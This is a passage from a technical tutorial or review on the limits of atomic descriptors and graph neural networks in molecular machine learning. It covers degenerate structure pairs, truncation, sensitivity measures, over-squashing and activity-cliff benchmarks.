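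9. Check whether the trained model predicts the right energy difference. Calculate the reference energies with the same quantum-mechanical method as the training data, because the published tetramer energies apply only to B3LYP. Comparing the difference within each pair avoids problems with different zero points. For pair 1, the B3LYP difference is 3.35 eV, so a model that predicts 0.1 eV has separated the structures but is still badly wrong about at least one of them.

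## Testing atomic descriptors built from small clusters of neighbours

Many interatomic models do not use message passing. For each atom, they calculate a descriptor, a list of numbers that summarises the positions of its neighbours. A regression model or a small neural network then predicts the atom's share of the energy from that list. SOAP (smooth overlap of atomic positions), the angle-based description in the water-tetramer experiment, is one such descriptor. Most of these descriptors effectively count small clusters of atoms, and two different environments can contain exactly the same clusters.

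### Correlation order

The correlation order $\nu$ of a descriptor is the number of neighbours it considers together with the central atom.

| Order | Cluster | What the descriptor records | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pair | one distance | list of distances |
| 2 | triangle | two distances and the angle between them | SOAP |
| 3 | tetrahedron | three distances and three angles | SNAP (spectral neighbor analysis potential) |
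| 4 | five atoms | four distances and six angles | trispectrum |

Some papers also count the central atom, so they call SOAP a three-body descriptor. At every order, the descriptor pools the clusters without recording which ones share a neighbour.

In practice, software does not store the clusters one by one. It replaces each neighbour with a smooth bump, usually a Gaussian, and adds the bumps up to get a density $\rho$. It then expresses the density in terms of radial functions $R_n$ and spherical harmonics $Y_{lm}$, which are standard patterns on a sphere:

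$$c_{nlm} = \int R_n(r)\, Y^*_{lm}(\hat{\mathbf{r}})\, \rho(\mathbf{r})\, d\mathbf{r}.$$

SOAP multiplies these coefficients in pairs and adds up the products over $m$, which gives numbers that stay the same when the structure rotates:

$$p_{nn'l} \propto \sum_m c_{nlm}\, c^*_{n'lm}.$$

A descriptor of order $\nu$ multiplies $\nu$ coefficients at a time. The calculation has to stop at some $n_{\max}$ and $l_{\max}$, so a descriptor can lose information by describing clusters too coarsely, as well as by pooling them.

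### The 2020 pairs

*On the Completeness of Atomic Structure Representations* (Pozdnyakov, Willatt and colleagues, 2020) gave counterexamples to many researchers' belief that triangles were enough to identify an atom's surroundings. In the simplest one, a central atom has four identical neighbours on a circle around it. For example, they can be at 0°, 45°, 90° and 225° in one structure and at 180°, 45°, 90° and 225° in the other. In both structures, the six pairs of neighbours form angles of 45°, 45°, 90°, 135°, 135° and 180° at the centre, so the triangles are the same. But only the first structure has three neighbours in a row at intervals of 45°, so a descriptor of order 3 can tell the two apart.

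A table of the dot products $\mathbf{r}_i \cdot \mathbf{r}_j$ of all the neighbours' positions, with one row and one column per neighbour, determines the structure up to rotation and reflection. Triangles can fail because they give the table's entries but not where each one belongs. If every neighbour is at a different distance from the centre, the distances show where each entry belongs. If some distances are equal, swapping two entries may produce another valid structure.

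In Pozdnyakov and colleagues' general construction, both structures contain neighbours at $(c, 0, d)$, $(e, f, g)$ and $(-e, -f, g)$. The fourth neighbour is at $(0, a, b)$ in one structure and $(0, -a, b)$ in the other. Its dot product with the first neighbour is $bd$ in both. Its dot products with the second and third are $bg + af$ and $bg - af$ in one structure, and the same values in reverse order in the other.

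The construction has seven free parameters, while four neighbours have nine independent coordinates, ignoring rotations. An environment must therefore meet two exact conditions to belong to such a pair, and a randomly chosen one almost never does. With three or fewer neighbours, triangles are always enough to tell environments apart.

Descriptors built from tetrahedra also fail to distinguish one pair of structures, in which the central atom has seven neighbours. Six of the neighbours form two identical triangles in parallel planes, one above the centre and one below, rotated relative to each other. The seventh lies on the axis, above the centre in one structure and the same distance below it in the other. Moving it to the other side swaps its position relative to the two triangles, so every tetrahedron in one structure still has a match in the other.

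### The methane experiments

Pozdnyakov and colleagues measured how these pairs affect energy predictions for methane (CH₄). They first distorted the molecule along a family of structures that SOAP confuses, then predicted its energy using the same type of regression model with different descriptors.

| Descriptor | Root-mean-square error (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|
| SOAP around the carbon | 12 |
| SOAP around the carbon and the hydrogens | 0.027 |
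| Order 3 around the carbon | 0.011 |

The first model also made large errors on structures close to the degenerate pairs. Adding the hydrogens' descriptors helps because two environments that look alike from the centre look different from some of the neighbours. In the example on the circle, one neighbour in the first structure is 45°, 45° and 180° from the others. No neighbour in the second structure has this set of angles, so even a list of distances from each neighbour distinguishes the two structures.

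The second experiment used about 3 million methane structures, with no degenerate pairs deliberately included. Pozdnyakov and colleagues placed the hydrogens at random in a cube around the carbon, discarded structures with two atoms less than 0.5 Å apart, and calculated the energies with a quantum-mechanical method. Their neural networks had two hidden layers of 300 units and summed contributions from all five atoms. They tested every network on the same 80,000 structures.

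As the training set grew, the SOAP network's error stopped falling much. With the full training set, a network that used order 3 had an error of about 0.5 kcal/mol, 40% lower than the SOAP network's, which implies an error of about 0.8 kcal/mol for SOAP. In separate checks with 100,000 training structures, finer SOAP settings and larger networks made little difference. But with little training data, SOAP could do better than order 3.

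Order 3 helps on these structures when data are plentiful, but degenerate pairs may not account for the whole 40%. Tetrahedra also give the network direct information about interactions among four atoms, which could make the energy easier to learn even if no pairs were degenerate.

### Ring patterns from music theory

Order-4 descriptors separate all the 2020 pairs, and for several years nobody knew of a pair they couldn't separate. Domina and Ceriotti then used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex to help find pairs whose descriptors are identical through order 7.

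Their main examples place identical neighbours on some of the equally spaced sites of a ring around the central atom. With 18 sites numbered from 0 to 17, one pair is

$$\{0,1,2,3,4,6,8,14,15\} \quad\text{and}\quad \{0,1,2,3,5,6,7,9,13\}.$$

The two patterns have the same number of neighbour pairs at every separation, including five pairs one site apart and five pairs two sites apart. All 84 groups of three also match. For example, each pattern contains three groups of three consecutive sites. The groups of four differ, because the first pattern has two groups of four consecutive sites (0–3 and 1–4) and the second has one.

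| Occupied sites | Sites on the ring | Identical through order |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 18 | 3 |
| 18 | 36 | 4 |
| 54 | 154 | 5 |
| 161 | 462 | 6 |
| 9,912 | 20,790 | 7 |

The next order separates each pair. The first two rows come from music theory, where the twelve notes of the octave form a ring. The C major chord occupies sites 0, 4 and 7. Transposing it rotates the pattern, and reflecting it gives C minor, at 0, 3 and 7. Music theorists count how often each small pattern of notes occurs in a larger collection, treating rotated and reflected patterns as the same. For atoms on a flat ring, this is equivalent to counting clusters. Nick Collins published a 9-of-18 pair in 1999, and John Mandereau and colleagues published the 18-of-36 pair in 2011.

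Each of the three larger pairs combines two small patterns that differ from their mirror images. The 54-of-154 pair uses three sites on a ring of 7 and three on a ring of 11. Because $154 = 2 \times 7 \times 11$, the remainders after division by 2, 7 and 11 together identify each site. An even-numbered site holds an atom if its remainder after division by 7 is in the first pattern, and an odd-numbered site holds an atom if its remainder after division by 11 is in the second. This gives $11 \times 3 + 7 \times 3 = 54$ atoms.

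The partner structure reverses the first small pattern and keeps the second. Reversing both would only turn the whole ring over, so a cluster distinguishes the two structures only if it shows the direction of both patterns. Two atoms look the same in either direction, so showing a direction takes at least three atoms from each pattern, or six in total. In the largest pair, each small pattern requires four, so the structures first differ at order 8. That pair has about $1.86 \times 10^{24}$ clusters of seven neighbours, too many to list, but this argument proves that the clusters match in the two structures. The construction cannot produce pairs that agree beyond order 9.

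The pairs can also be three-dimensional. Copying the pattern onto two parallel rings, one above the central atom and one below, leaves the two structures identical up to the same order.

Domina and Ceriotti got their strongest results from long exchanges with the language models. They also ran 32 separate searches with standard prompts that told the models to ignore work published after 2019. These searches mostly produced four-neighbour pairs for order 2. None recovered the full seven-neighbour pair published in a 2020 paper, although the models had almost certainly seen that paper in training.

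### Losses from truncation

A descriptor with a high nominal order can still fail to separate two structures. Nigam, Pozdnyakov and colleagues (2024), in *Completeness of Atomic Structure Representations*, calculated energies for 4,000 pairs of eight-atom boron clusters based on the seven-neighbour construction. They trained models that used only the central atom's descriptor and tested them on 500 pairs. Models with order-3 features had a relative error of 1.00 on the energy difference within a pair, the same as always predicting no difference. Order-7 features cover all seven neighbours at once and should separate every pair, but a linear model using them still had an error of 0.887 because the features were too coarse. A neural network using the same features reduced the error to 0.431.

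Domina and Ceriotti give a rule for constructing structures that a truncated descriptor cannot separate. A ring of 9 atoms and a ring of 10 share an axis but lie at different distances from the central atom, and the second ring is turned by an angle $\alpha$. As with the symmetric neighbourhoods in the plane, the contributions of $q$ evenly spaced atoms to the coefficient $c_{nlm}$ cancel unless $q$ divides $m$, which lies between $-l$ and $l$. With $l_{\max} = 10$, the first ring therefore contributes only at $m = 0$ and $\pm 9$, and the second only at $m = 0$ and $\pm 10$.

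Turning the second ring multiplies its contribution by $e^{-im\alpha}$. In a product that stays the same under rotation, the values of $m$ add up to zero. For the product to depend on $\alpha$, the factors from the second ring must add up to a multiple of 10 other than zero, and those from the first must cancel it with a multiple of 9. The smallest number that works is 90. A descriptor of order 8 has at most eight factors of at most 10 each, so it can reach only 80, and $\alpha$ has no effect on any of its features. In general, two rings whose sizes $q_1$ and $q_2$ have no common divisor can turn freely without changing the descriptor if

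$$q_1 q_2 > \nu_{\max}\, l_{\max}.$$

The structure itself repeats only every $360°/90 = 4°$, so a turn of 2° produces a different arrangement with the same descriptor.

This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. The values of $|m|$ must add up to at least 90 for each ring, or 180 in total, so $2q_1q_2 > \nu_{\max} l_{\max}$ is enough. Raising the order to 9 therefore does not separate the two structures. With $l_{\max} = 10$, the first product that depends on $\alpha$ has ten factors with $m = 9$ and nine with $m = -10$, which is order 19.

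SOAP can also fail to distinguish structures made of much smaller rings. With $l_{\max} = 9$, as in the methane experiment, a triangle of neighbours can rotate relative to a square without changing the central atom's descriptor, because $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$ is more than $2 \times 9 = 18$. A complete list of triangles would distinguish these structures, so the collision comes from truncation and disappears once $l_{\max}$ reaches 12.

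### The dispute over nearly constant descriptors

A descriptor may also change so little between two structures that a model cannot use the difference. Parsaeifard and Goedecker (2021), in *Manifolds of quasi-constant SOAP and ACSF fingerprints*, looked for such cases in ammonia and methane with SOAP and with ACSF (atom-centered symmetry functions), another order-2 descriptor. Starting from a distorted molecule, they repeatedly moved the atoms in the direction that changed the central atom's descriptor least. The atoms moved in loops, up to about 0.15 Å across in methane. SOAP changed by less than $5 \times 10^{-4}$ along the loops, compared with about $10^{-2}$ for random movements of similar size.

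Parsaeifard and Goedecker then trained neural networks on an artificial energy that depended only on torsion angles, which involve four atoms. The networks could not learn this energy along the loops, even when the training data included structures from them. Methane's real energy varied by only about 0.6 kcal/mol along a loop, but they point out that torsional energies of this size matter in protein folding.

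In *Comment on "Manifolds of quasi-constant SOAP and ACSF fingerprints"*, Pozdnyakov, Willatt and colleagues (2022) replied that SOAP cannot be exactly constant along a continuous path. A finite number of neighbours allows only finitely many ways to rearrange the table of dot products, so only finitely many structures can share a descriptor. They attributed the small changes in the descriptor to nearby pairs of structures whose descriptors are exactly the same. Their network learned the energy approximately along a similar loop after they added 20 structures from the loop, a tenth of the total, to the training set.

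Parsaeifard, Krummenacher and Goedecker, in *Response to comment on "Manifolds of quasi-constant SOAP and ACSF fingerprints"*, objected that SOAP varied about ten times more on this loop than on their original one. On the original loop, adding 1,000 loop structures to 24,000 ordinary ones did not help, and adding 16,000 helped only partly. Training on one loop also did not help with another, and there are far too many loops to include them all in the training data.

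The two sets of results are compatible. More data can help a model tell structures apart when their descriptors differ slightly, but never when the descriptors are identical, and the amount needed depends on the size of the difference. Both groups agree that using the descriptors of all the atoms removes the problem in these molecules, because the distances between the hydrogens change along the loops. Parsaeifard and colleagues add that a model would then have to represent torsional energies indirectly, which would reduce accuracy by an unknown amount.

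### How much the pairs matter

Domina and Ceriotti describe their high-order pairs as very far from any plausible chemical structure. No real atom has 9,912 neighbours at exactly the same distance. The pairs also rely on identical neighbours, so mixing chemical elements usually makes them distinguishable. The four-neighbour pairs are more realistic, since many carbon atoms have four neighbours, but an energy model that sums contributions from all atoms distinguishes those too. According to Domina and Ceriotti, only descriptors limited to distances have known pairs that remain identical from every atom.

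Adding up contributions does not help with a property of one atom, such as the carbon's chemical shift in nuclear magnetic resonance. Pozdnyakov and colleagues found that this shift differs strongly between the two members of a methane pair, but a model that predicts it from the carbon's SOAP descriptor alone must give the same value for both. Message passing can solve this by bringing in information from the neighbours' surroundings. *Machine learning of electronic structure and atomistic properties from the external potential* (2026) shows that a related method, multiplying matrices that describe pairs of atoms, separates a pair that SOAP confuses without increasing the angular resolution.

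Even when a descriptor can tell structures apart, a model that uses it may be unable to fit their energies. Pozdnyakov and colleagues give four structures that can be distinguished by the lists of distances around each atom, but they contain only three different kinds of atomic environment. A model that assigns one energy to each kind of environment has only three values to adjust, so it generally can't fit all four total energies.

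The effect of moving from order-2 to order-3 descriptors also depends on the number of neighbours. Pozdnyakov and colleagues measured the distance between pairs of silicon environments with each type of descriptor. With a cutoff of 2.8 Å, which includes only nearest neighbours, some pairs were almost 30 times further apart at order 3 than at order 2. With a cutoff of 5.0 Å, they were at most about twice as far apart. Order 3 made little difference to energy predictions at either cutoff.

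### Testing a descriptor at its actual settings

The test needs only the descriptor code and a few structures. In each pair below, one neighbour moves to the opposite side of the central atom, which is at the origin.

| Pair | Neighbours in both structures | Neighbour that moves | Identical through order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 45°, 90° and 225° on a circle | 0° or 180° | 2 |
| Two triangles | (1, 0, 0.4), (0, 1, 0.4), (0.6, 0.8, 0.4), (5/13, 12/13, −0.4), (−12/13, 5/13, −0.4), (−33/65, 56/65, −0.4) | (0, 0, ±1.4) | 3 |
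| Twisted prism | (7, 11, 13), (7, −11, −13), (7, 13, −11), (7, −13, 11), (−7, 11, −13), (−7, −11, 13), (−7, 13, 11), (−7, −13, −11), (0, 3, 0), (0, 0, 3), (0, 5, 0), (0, −5, 0) | (±2, 0, 0) | 4 |

The last row applies to descriptors that ignore reflection. Those that keep the sign of volumes separate the twisted prisms at order 4.

1. Write down the order, the cutoff, $n_{\max}$, $l_{\max}$, the width of the Gaussians and any compression of the features. Pozdnyakov and colleagues, for instance, reduced their order-3 features for methane to 2,000 combinations. Test the compressed features, since those are what the model receives.
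2. Give all neighbours the same element and scale each pair to fit well inside the cutoff. Keep the coordinates in full precision.
3. Calculate the central atom's descriptor for both structures, and for several rotated copies of each to measure the numerical noise.
4. Compare the result with the table. SOAP should separate none of the pairs, and SNAP only the first. If a descriptor separates a pair that its order cannot, look for an error in the coordinates or the code.
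5. If it fails on a pair that its order should separate, raise $n_{\max}$ and $l_{\max}$. A difference that appears only then was lost to truncation. Pozdnyakov, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Local invertibility and sensitivity of atomic structure-feature mappings*, show that narrower Gaussians need more functions to describe them, so change the width separately.
6. Build a two-ring pair for the descriptor's own settings. For order 3 and $l_{\max} = 6$, a triangle and a square are enough, because 24 is more than 18. Turn one ring by 15° and check that the central descriptor stays the same.
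7. Look for close calls in the real data by comparing order-2 and order-3 distances between environments, as in the silicon study. Pairs that are close at order 2 but far apart at order 3 deserve a check of their energies or other target values.
8. Run the round-trip test on the descriptor. *Reconstructing local environments from concise atomistic representations* (2026) did this for five of the boron pairs, and the search from an order-3 descriptor ended at either one of the two structures.
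9. Repeat the comparison with the descriptors of all atoms, and then with the complete model. If only the central descriptors match, the collision limits predictions for that atom but need not limit the total energy.

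## Measuring separation that is possible but weak

A test for identical descriptors or outputs shows only whether they differ, and the difference can be too small to be useful. The smallest difference that Dym and colleagues counted as a separation was $7.7 \times 10^{-12}$. To turn this into an energy difference of 1 eV, a later layer would have to multiply it by more than a hundred billion. A trained model whose outputs for two structures differ this little passes the test but still makes nearly the same errors as a model that cannot separate them at all.

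### Structures close to a degenerate pair

Exact degenerate pairs are rare, but they also affect the structures around them. Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti point out that practical models are smooth, so a small movement of the atoms changes the prediction only a little. Suppose that moving the atoms by a total distance $\delta$ changes the prediction $f$ by at most $L\delta$. Let $A^+$ and $A^-$ be a degenerate pair, so that $f(A^+) = f(A^-)$. If $B^+$ is within $\delta$ of $A^+$ and $B^-$ is within $\delta$ of $A^-$, then

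$$|f(B^+) - f(B^-)| \;\le\; |f(B^+) - f(A^+)| + |f(A^-) - f(B^-)| \;\le\; 2L\delta.$$

In the first pair of water tetramers, the true energies differ by 3.35 eV. If a model gives both members the same energy, and its energy changes by at most 5 eV per ångström, it can predict a difference of at most 0.5 eV between two structures that are each 0.05 Å from a different member. If the true energy changes no faster than that, the correct difference is at least 2.85 eV. To fit it, the model would need a slope of at least 28.5 eV per ångström. With slopes that steep, each training energy does little to constrain the model's predictions for nearby structures.

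### The separation ratio

A separation ratio shows how much of the true difference between two objects a trained model reproduces. For objects $A$ and $B$ with true values $y_A$ and $y_B$, it is

$$s = \frac{f(A) - f(B)}{y_A - y_B}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the model predicts the full difference between the two objects, 0 means it predicts none, and a negative ratio means it puts them in the wrong order. The difference in output must also be much larger than the relabelling noise, the largest change in output from renumbering or rotating the same object.

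The ratio sets a lower limit on the error. The model's errors on $A$ and $B$ differ by $(s-1)(y_A - y_B)$, and they are smallest overall when they are equal in size and opposite in sign. The root-mean-square error on the pair is therefore at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,|1-s|\,|y_A - y_B|.$$

When $s = 0$, the formula gives half the gap, which is the limit for a distance-based network on the tetramers. The table shows the results for three hypothetical models on the first tetramer pair, with relabelling noise of $10^{-6}$ eV.

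| Model | Difference in output (eV) | Difference divided by noise | Separation ratio | Lowest possible error (eV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.000002 | 2 | 0.0000006 | 1.675 |
| B | 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.03 | 1.625 |
| C | 3.0 | 3,000,000 | 0.90 | 0.175 |

Rounding could account for the whole difference in model A. Model B clearly separates the structures, but this reduces its lowest possible error by only 3%.

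For a set of pairs, one can combine the predicted differences $\Delta f_i$ and the true differences $\Delta y_i$ into a single ratio:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i \Delta f_i\, \Delta y_i}{\sum_i \Delta y_i^2}.$$

This gives more weight to pairs with large true differences. Otherwise, pairs with small true differences would distort the average, because a slight error in either value can greatly change their ratio.

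It helps to calculate the ratio on training pairs first. A low ratio on new objects may only mean that the training data lacked information about the difference. For training pairs, the model received both correct answers, so a low ratio points to a weak representation, training that stopped too early, or a penalty that made the model too smooth.

### How strongly a descriptor responds to small movements

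A descriptor's sensitivity can be measured without choosing pairs of structures in advance. Pozdnyakov and colleagues (2021) do this by calculating the Jacobian, a table of how fast each feature changes with each atomic coordinate. Each of its singular values corresponds to a pattern of atomic movement. If the atoms move a small distance $\varepsilon$ in a pattern with singular value $\mu$, the descriptor changes by $\mu\varepsilon$. Shifting or rotating the whole structure always gives a singular value of zero. Any other value near zero means the descriptor hardly responds to a real change of shape.

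Their simplest example is a particle at position $x$ on a line, described only by $\cos x$. The positions $\pi + \varepsilon$ and $\pi - \varepsilon$ form a degenerate pair because they have the same cosine. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, both positions approach $\pi$, where the cosine's slope is zero. Moving the particle from $\pi + 0.01$ to $\pi + 0.02$ changes the descriptor by only 0.00015, while a move of the same size near $\pi/2$ changes it by 0.01.

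Methane shows the same effect where two families of degenerate structures cross. Along one direction, the energy changes in proportion to the movement, but the carbon's SOAP descriptor changes only with the square of the movement. Pozdnyakov and colleagues trained a regression model on nine structures around such a crossing. Its errors were very large even on some of the training structures.

A zero singular value can also be correct. In a symmetrical methane molecule, lengthening two bonds and shortening the other two gives the same shape as doing the reverse. The energy is therefore the same both ways, and a smooth descriptor should have zero slope at the symmetrical shape. Pozdnyakov and colleagues also tested a fingerprint made of sorted eigenvalues, which changes abruptly there. Its energy errors around the symmetrical molecule were considerably higher than SOAP's until they smoothed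 the fingerprint. One should therefore compare the descriptor's response with that of the target property before treating low sensitivity as a fault.

Parsaeifard and Goedecker used the squares of the singular values to find their loops of structures with nearly constant descriptors. For SOAP in ammonia, the smallest square was five to six orders of magnitude below the largest. The descriptor was therefore about 300 to 1,000 times less sensitive to the movement that changed it least than to the movement that changed it most. They could construct such loops from any starting structure not too close to high symmetry.

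Pozdnyakov and colleagues later showed that sensitivity falls as a structure approaches a crossing, and that wide Gaussians spread the problem over a larger region. For the atomic density itself, before the step that removes the effect of rotation, the 2021 study gives the estimate

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}}{\mu_{\min}} - 1 \;\lesssim\; e^{-r_0^2/8\sigma^2} + e^{-c\,\sigma \min(n_{\max},\, l_{\max})}.$$

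Here $\sigma$ is the width of the Gaussians, $r_0$ is the shortest distance between two neighbours, and $c$ is a constant. The first term comes from overlapping Gaussians. With $r_0 = 1$ Å, reducing $\sigma$ from 0.3 to 0.1 Å lowers this term from 0.25 to about 0.000004. The second term comes from using too few functions, and it grows as the Gaussians become narrower. Better settings can reduce both terms, but they cannot remove a zero caused by degenerate pairs. Parsaeifard and Goedecker reduced $\sigma$ by the same amount for methane. The smallest value rose, but the loops barely changed and their network still failed to learn torsional energies along them.

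### Over-squashing and message passing complexity

In graph networks, a difference can also become too weak as it passes between distant nodes. If every node has three neighbours, as many as 93 other nodes can lie within five steps of a given node. Five rounds of message passing must compress the information from all of them into one fixed-size vector. Researchers call the resulting loss of information over-squashing.

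Kemper and colleagues measure this difficulty with a version of colour refinement that loses messages at random. A message to node $v$ survives with probability $1/(d_v + 1)$, where $d_v$ is the number of neighbours of $v$. The same probability applies to the message by which a node keeps its own colour. For a given task, the message passing complexity is

$$\mathrm{MPC} = -\log P(\text{the surviving messages determine the correct answer}).$$

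The complexity is zero if the information needed for the answer is certain to arrive. It is infinite if even ordinary colour refinement cannot determine the answer in the same number of rounds, so the measure preserves all the impossibility results for message passing.

Suppose a label has to travel five steps through a graph in which every node has three neighbours, and only one route is short enough. The probability that all five messages survive is $(1/4)^5 = 1/1{,}024$, so the complexity, which is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, is about 6.9. For ten steps and ten layers, it is about 13.9.

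A virtual node, an extra node joined to all the others, provides a shortcut. In a graph with 50 nodes, the message reaches the virtual node with probability about 1/50, and then reaches the receiver with probability 1/5, because the receiver now has four neighbours. Two layers are enough, and the complexity is at most about 5.5 at any distance. Yet the virtual node does not let colour refinement separate any more graphs.

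The survival probability represents how a node's influence is diluted by that of its neighbours. Real networks do not drop messages at random, so experiments have to test whether the measure predicts what trained networks do.

### Retaining a label and passing it on

Kemper and colleagues first tested whether networks could retain a node's own label. They generated 2,000 random training graphs with 50 nodes, gave each node three neighbours and one of ten labels, and trained networks to return each node's label after different numbers of layers. The task requires no information from other nodes, and colour refinement solves it at any depth. But most of the trained networks became less accurate as layers were added, and using vectors with 128 numbers instead of 32 did not prevent this. Message passing complexity rose with depth, and for most architectures accuracy fell with each increase in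 complexity.

GraphSAGE and CIN were exceptions and remained perfectly accurate. Both networks have separate weights for a node's own vector, so they can learn to preserve it. Message passing complexity does not account for these weights.

In the second experiment, one node had to report the label of a source node at a chosen distance. The source had one of ten labels, and all other nodes had labels from a different set. Every network had five layers. The networks needed more training data as the distance grew, and at distance five all of them failed except the one with a virtual node. Five layers are enough for the label to reach the reporting node, so colour refinement would still have solved the task. The networks that failed included GSN and CIN, which can separate more graphs than colour refinement. Kemper and colleagues found the same pattern on graphs of real peptides.

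One can estimate the complexity for another task of this kind by simulation:

1. Place the label at the source node.
2. In each round, let every message that carries the label survive with its own probability.
3. After the last round, check whether the receiver has the label.
4. Repeat this many times and take the negative logarithm of the share of successes.

Kemper and colleagues ran 1,000 trials for each of 100 graphs. If each trial had a 1/1,024 chance of success, more than a third of these 1,000-trial runs would contain no successes, so long distances need more trials. The results are most useful for comparing distances, depths or architectures. There is no fixed value at which a network will fail.

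The way a network combines messages also matters. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (Sverdlov, 2026) describes FSW-GNN, a message-passing network whose aggregation step keeps different collections of neighbours measurably apart. On two tasks that require sending information across a graph, it was 100% accurate at every distance tested, up to 15. Message passing complexity depends only on which nodes exchange messages, so it is the same for FSW-GNN as for any other message-passing network of equal depth on the same graph. A high value therefore suggests that common designs may struggle, but a better aggregation step may overcome the difficulty.

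### Distances that grade similarity

Colour refinement treats all graphs that it separates as equally different. *Tree Mover's Distance* (2022) instead measures how much two graphs differ. It describes each node by a tree of its neighbours, their neighbours and so on, which contains the same information as the node's colour. It then matches the trees of the two graphs so that the total difference between matched trees is as small as possible, and uses this total as the distance.

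If a ring and a chain have the same number of carbons, all with the feature 1, their trees of immediate neighbours differ only at the two ends of the chain, where each carbon lacks one neighbour. If each missing neighbour adds 1 to the distance, the distance is 2 for any number of carbons. Per carbon, it is 0.33 for molecules with six carbons and 0.033 for those with sixty. A network that averages over the atoms after one round will therefore usually separate the larger molecules much more weakly, although colour refinement separates both pairs in the first round. By contrast, decalin and bicyclopentyl have distance zero at any tree depth.

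The distance also limits how far apart the outputs of a network can be. If layer $l$ magnifies differences by a factor of at most $K_l$, the outputs can differ by no more than the product of these factors times the distance, with suitable weights for the levels of the trees. This is only an upper limit, and a network could still give both graphs almost the same output. Sverdlov therefore asks for a lower limit as well. For a network $F$ and a graph distance $\rho$, there should be positive constants $c$ and $C$ with

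$$c\,\rho(G,H) \;\le\; \lVert F(G) - F(H)\rVert \;\le\; C\,\rho(G,H).$$

The ratio $C/c$ limits how unevenly the network can separate pairs of graphs that are equally far apart. If it is 10, the outputs of one pair can be at most ten times as far apart as those of another pair at the same distance. Sverdlov proves that FSW-GNN satisfies both limits for graphs of bounded size.

*Fine-grained Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses distributions instead of trees. The first level records the share of all nodes that are neighbours of a given node. The next records how these shares are distributed among its neighbours, and further levels do the same. *Generalization, Expressivity, and Universality of Graph Neural Networks on Attributed Graphs* (2024) extends the method to graphs with node features. The method suits dense graphs better than molecules. In a molecule with 50 atoms and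 at most four neighbours per atom, no share exceeds 0.08, so differences in bonding have little effect on the result.

Kemper and colleagues point out that none of these distances accounts for the property a model has to predict. Two molecules can be very close by any structural measure and still have very different values of that property.

### Activity cliffs

Drug researchers call such cases activity cliffs, where two similar molecules act on the same protein but one is far more potent. Van Tilborg and colleagues collected many of them in MoleculeACE, a benchmark with 30 datasets, one for each protein target. Surendran and Miranda-Quintana (2026) report in *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?* that it contains 35,632 different molecules. The benchmark gives potency as the inhibition constant $K_i$, which is lower for a more potent molecule.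 Two molecules form a cliff if at least one of three similarity scores exceeds 0.9 and their $K_i$ values differ at least tenfold.

The original MoleculeACE study found that simple models using molecular fingerprints often predicted potency better than graph networks. A fingerprint lists the fragments that occur around the atoms of a molecule. Programs compute it by repeatedly hashing each atom with its neighbours, much as in colour refinement. Given the same atom and bond features, a fingerprint cannot separate two molecules that colour refinement fails to separate, so greater expressiveness cannot explain the better predictions.

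*GraphCliff* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with newer networks. The table gives average errors in $\log_{10} K_i$ over the 30 targets. SVM (support vector machine) is a standard regression method, and Chemprop is a message-passing network designed for molecules.

| Model | All molecules | Cliff molecules | Other molecules | Cliff error divided by other error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
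| Fingerprint with SVM | 0.671 | 0.751 | 0.629 | 1.19 |
| GraphCliff | 0.665 | 0.757 | 0.619 | 1.22 |
| Chemprop | 0.730 | 0.816 | 0.694 | 1.18 |
| GCN | 0.914 | 0.974 | 0.892 | 1.09 |
| MPNN | 1.094 | 1.120 | 1.087 | 1.03 |

An error of 0.751 means that a predicted $K_i$ is typically wrong by a factor of about 5.6. The two weakest networks do almost as badly on other molecules as on cliff molecules, so their high cliff errors are not good evidence of a special difficulty with cliffs.

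Kim and colleagues also examined a cliff in which replacing a CH<sub>2</sub> group with C=O raised $K_i$ from 4.1 to 127 nanomolar, a 31-fold loss of potency. The less potent molecule was in the training set and the other was in the test set. Chemprop's vectors for the two molecules had a cosine similarity of 0.997, where 1 means the same direction, and its prediction for the test molecule was wrong by 0.68. GraphCliff's vectors had a similarity of 0.972, and its error was 0.02. If both models fitted the training molecule exactly, the separation ratios were about 0.55 for Chemprop and 1.01 for GraphCliff. Chemprop would then have predicted about half the true difference from two almost parallel vectors, so a high cosine similarity does not by itself show that a model has lost the distinction.

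The paper attributes such failures to repeated averaging, arguing that it makes the effect of a change at one atom shrink exponentially with depth. This explanation is incomplete. Changing the feature of one atom in a ring changes the total over the ring by the same amount, however many times each atom is then averaged with its neighbours. Averaging gradually erases where the change occurred, and in a large molecule the change is also a small part of the whole.

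### Recent attempts to predict cliffs

Surendran and Miranda-Quintana tried to fix this directly by adding terms to the training loss that draw together the vectors of molecules with similar potency and push apart those with different potency. On the target they examined closely, the distances between vectors then matched differences in potency much better than after ordinary training. But the predictions hardly improved. The best average errors on cliff molecules were 0.762 and 0.766, close to the results for GraphCliff and the fingerprint model. Separating two vectors helps little if the network still cannot predict which molecule is more potent, or by how much.

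Their results also cast doubt on the poor scores of ordinary graph networks. Their GCN, trained with the usual loss, had an average error of 0.674 on all molecules, compared with 0.914 for the GCN in Kim and colleagues' table. The two studies used different input features and tuning, and perhaps split the training and test data differently. Such choices can evidently affect the error more than the choice between a graph network and a fingerprint.

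Adding information to the molecular graph may help more. *qcGEM* (2026), which adds quantum-chemical information, had the lowest average error of 33 representations on the 30 MoleculeACE tasks, both overall and on cliff molecules alone. But *Accurate prediction of activity cliff compounds based on bioactivity profiles* (2026) warns that many reports of high accuracy in predicting cliffs depend on information leaking from the training set into the test set. Without such leaks, predictions from chemical structure are at best moderately accurate.

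Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Molecular Similarity Works*, extended the idea to calculated properties. They scored pairs of QM9 molecules by similarity and difference in property, and split many high-scoring pairs so that one molecule was in the training data and the other in the test data. All five models they tested had errors at least 15% higher in the regions with the most severe cliffs. However, the pairs' average similarity was only about 0.11 even in the most severe quarter, on a scale where 1 means identical fingerprints, so they were not cliffs in the MoleculeACE sense. Property differences in the most severe quarter were also about 2.5 to 2.7 times as large as in the mildest quarter, which may explain much of the extra error.

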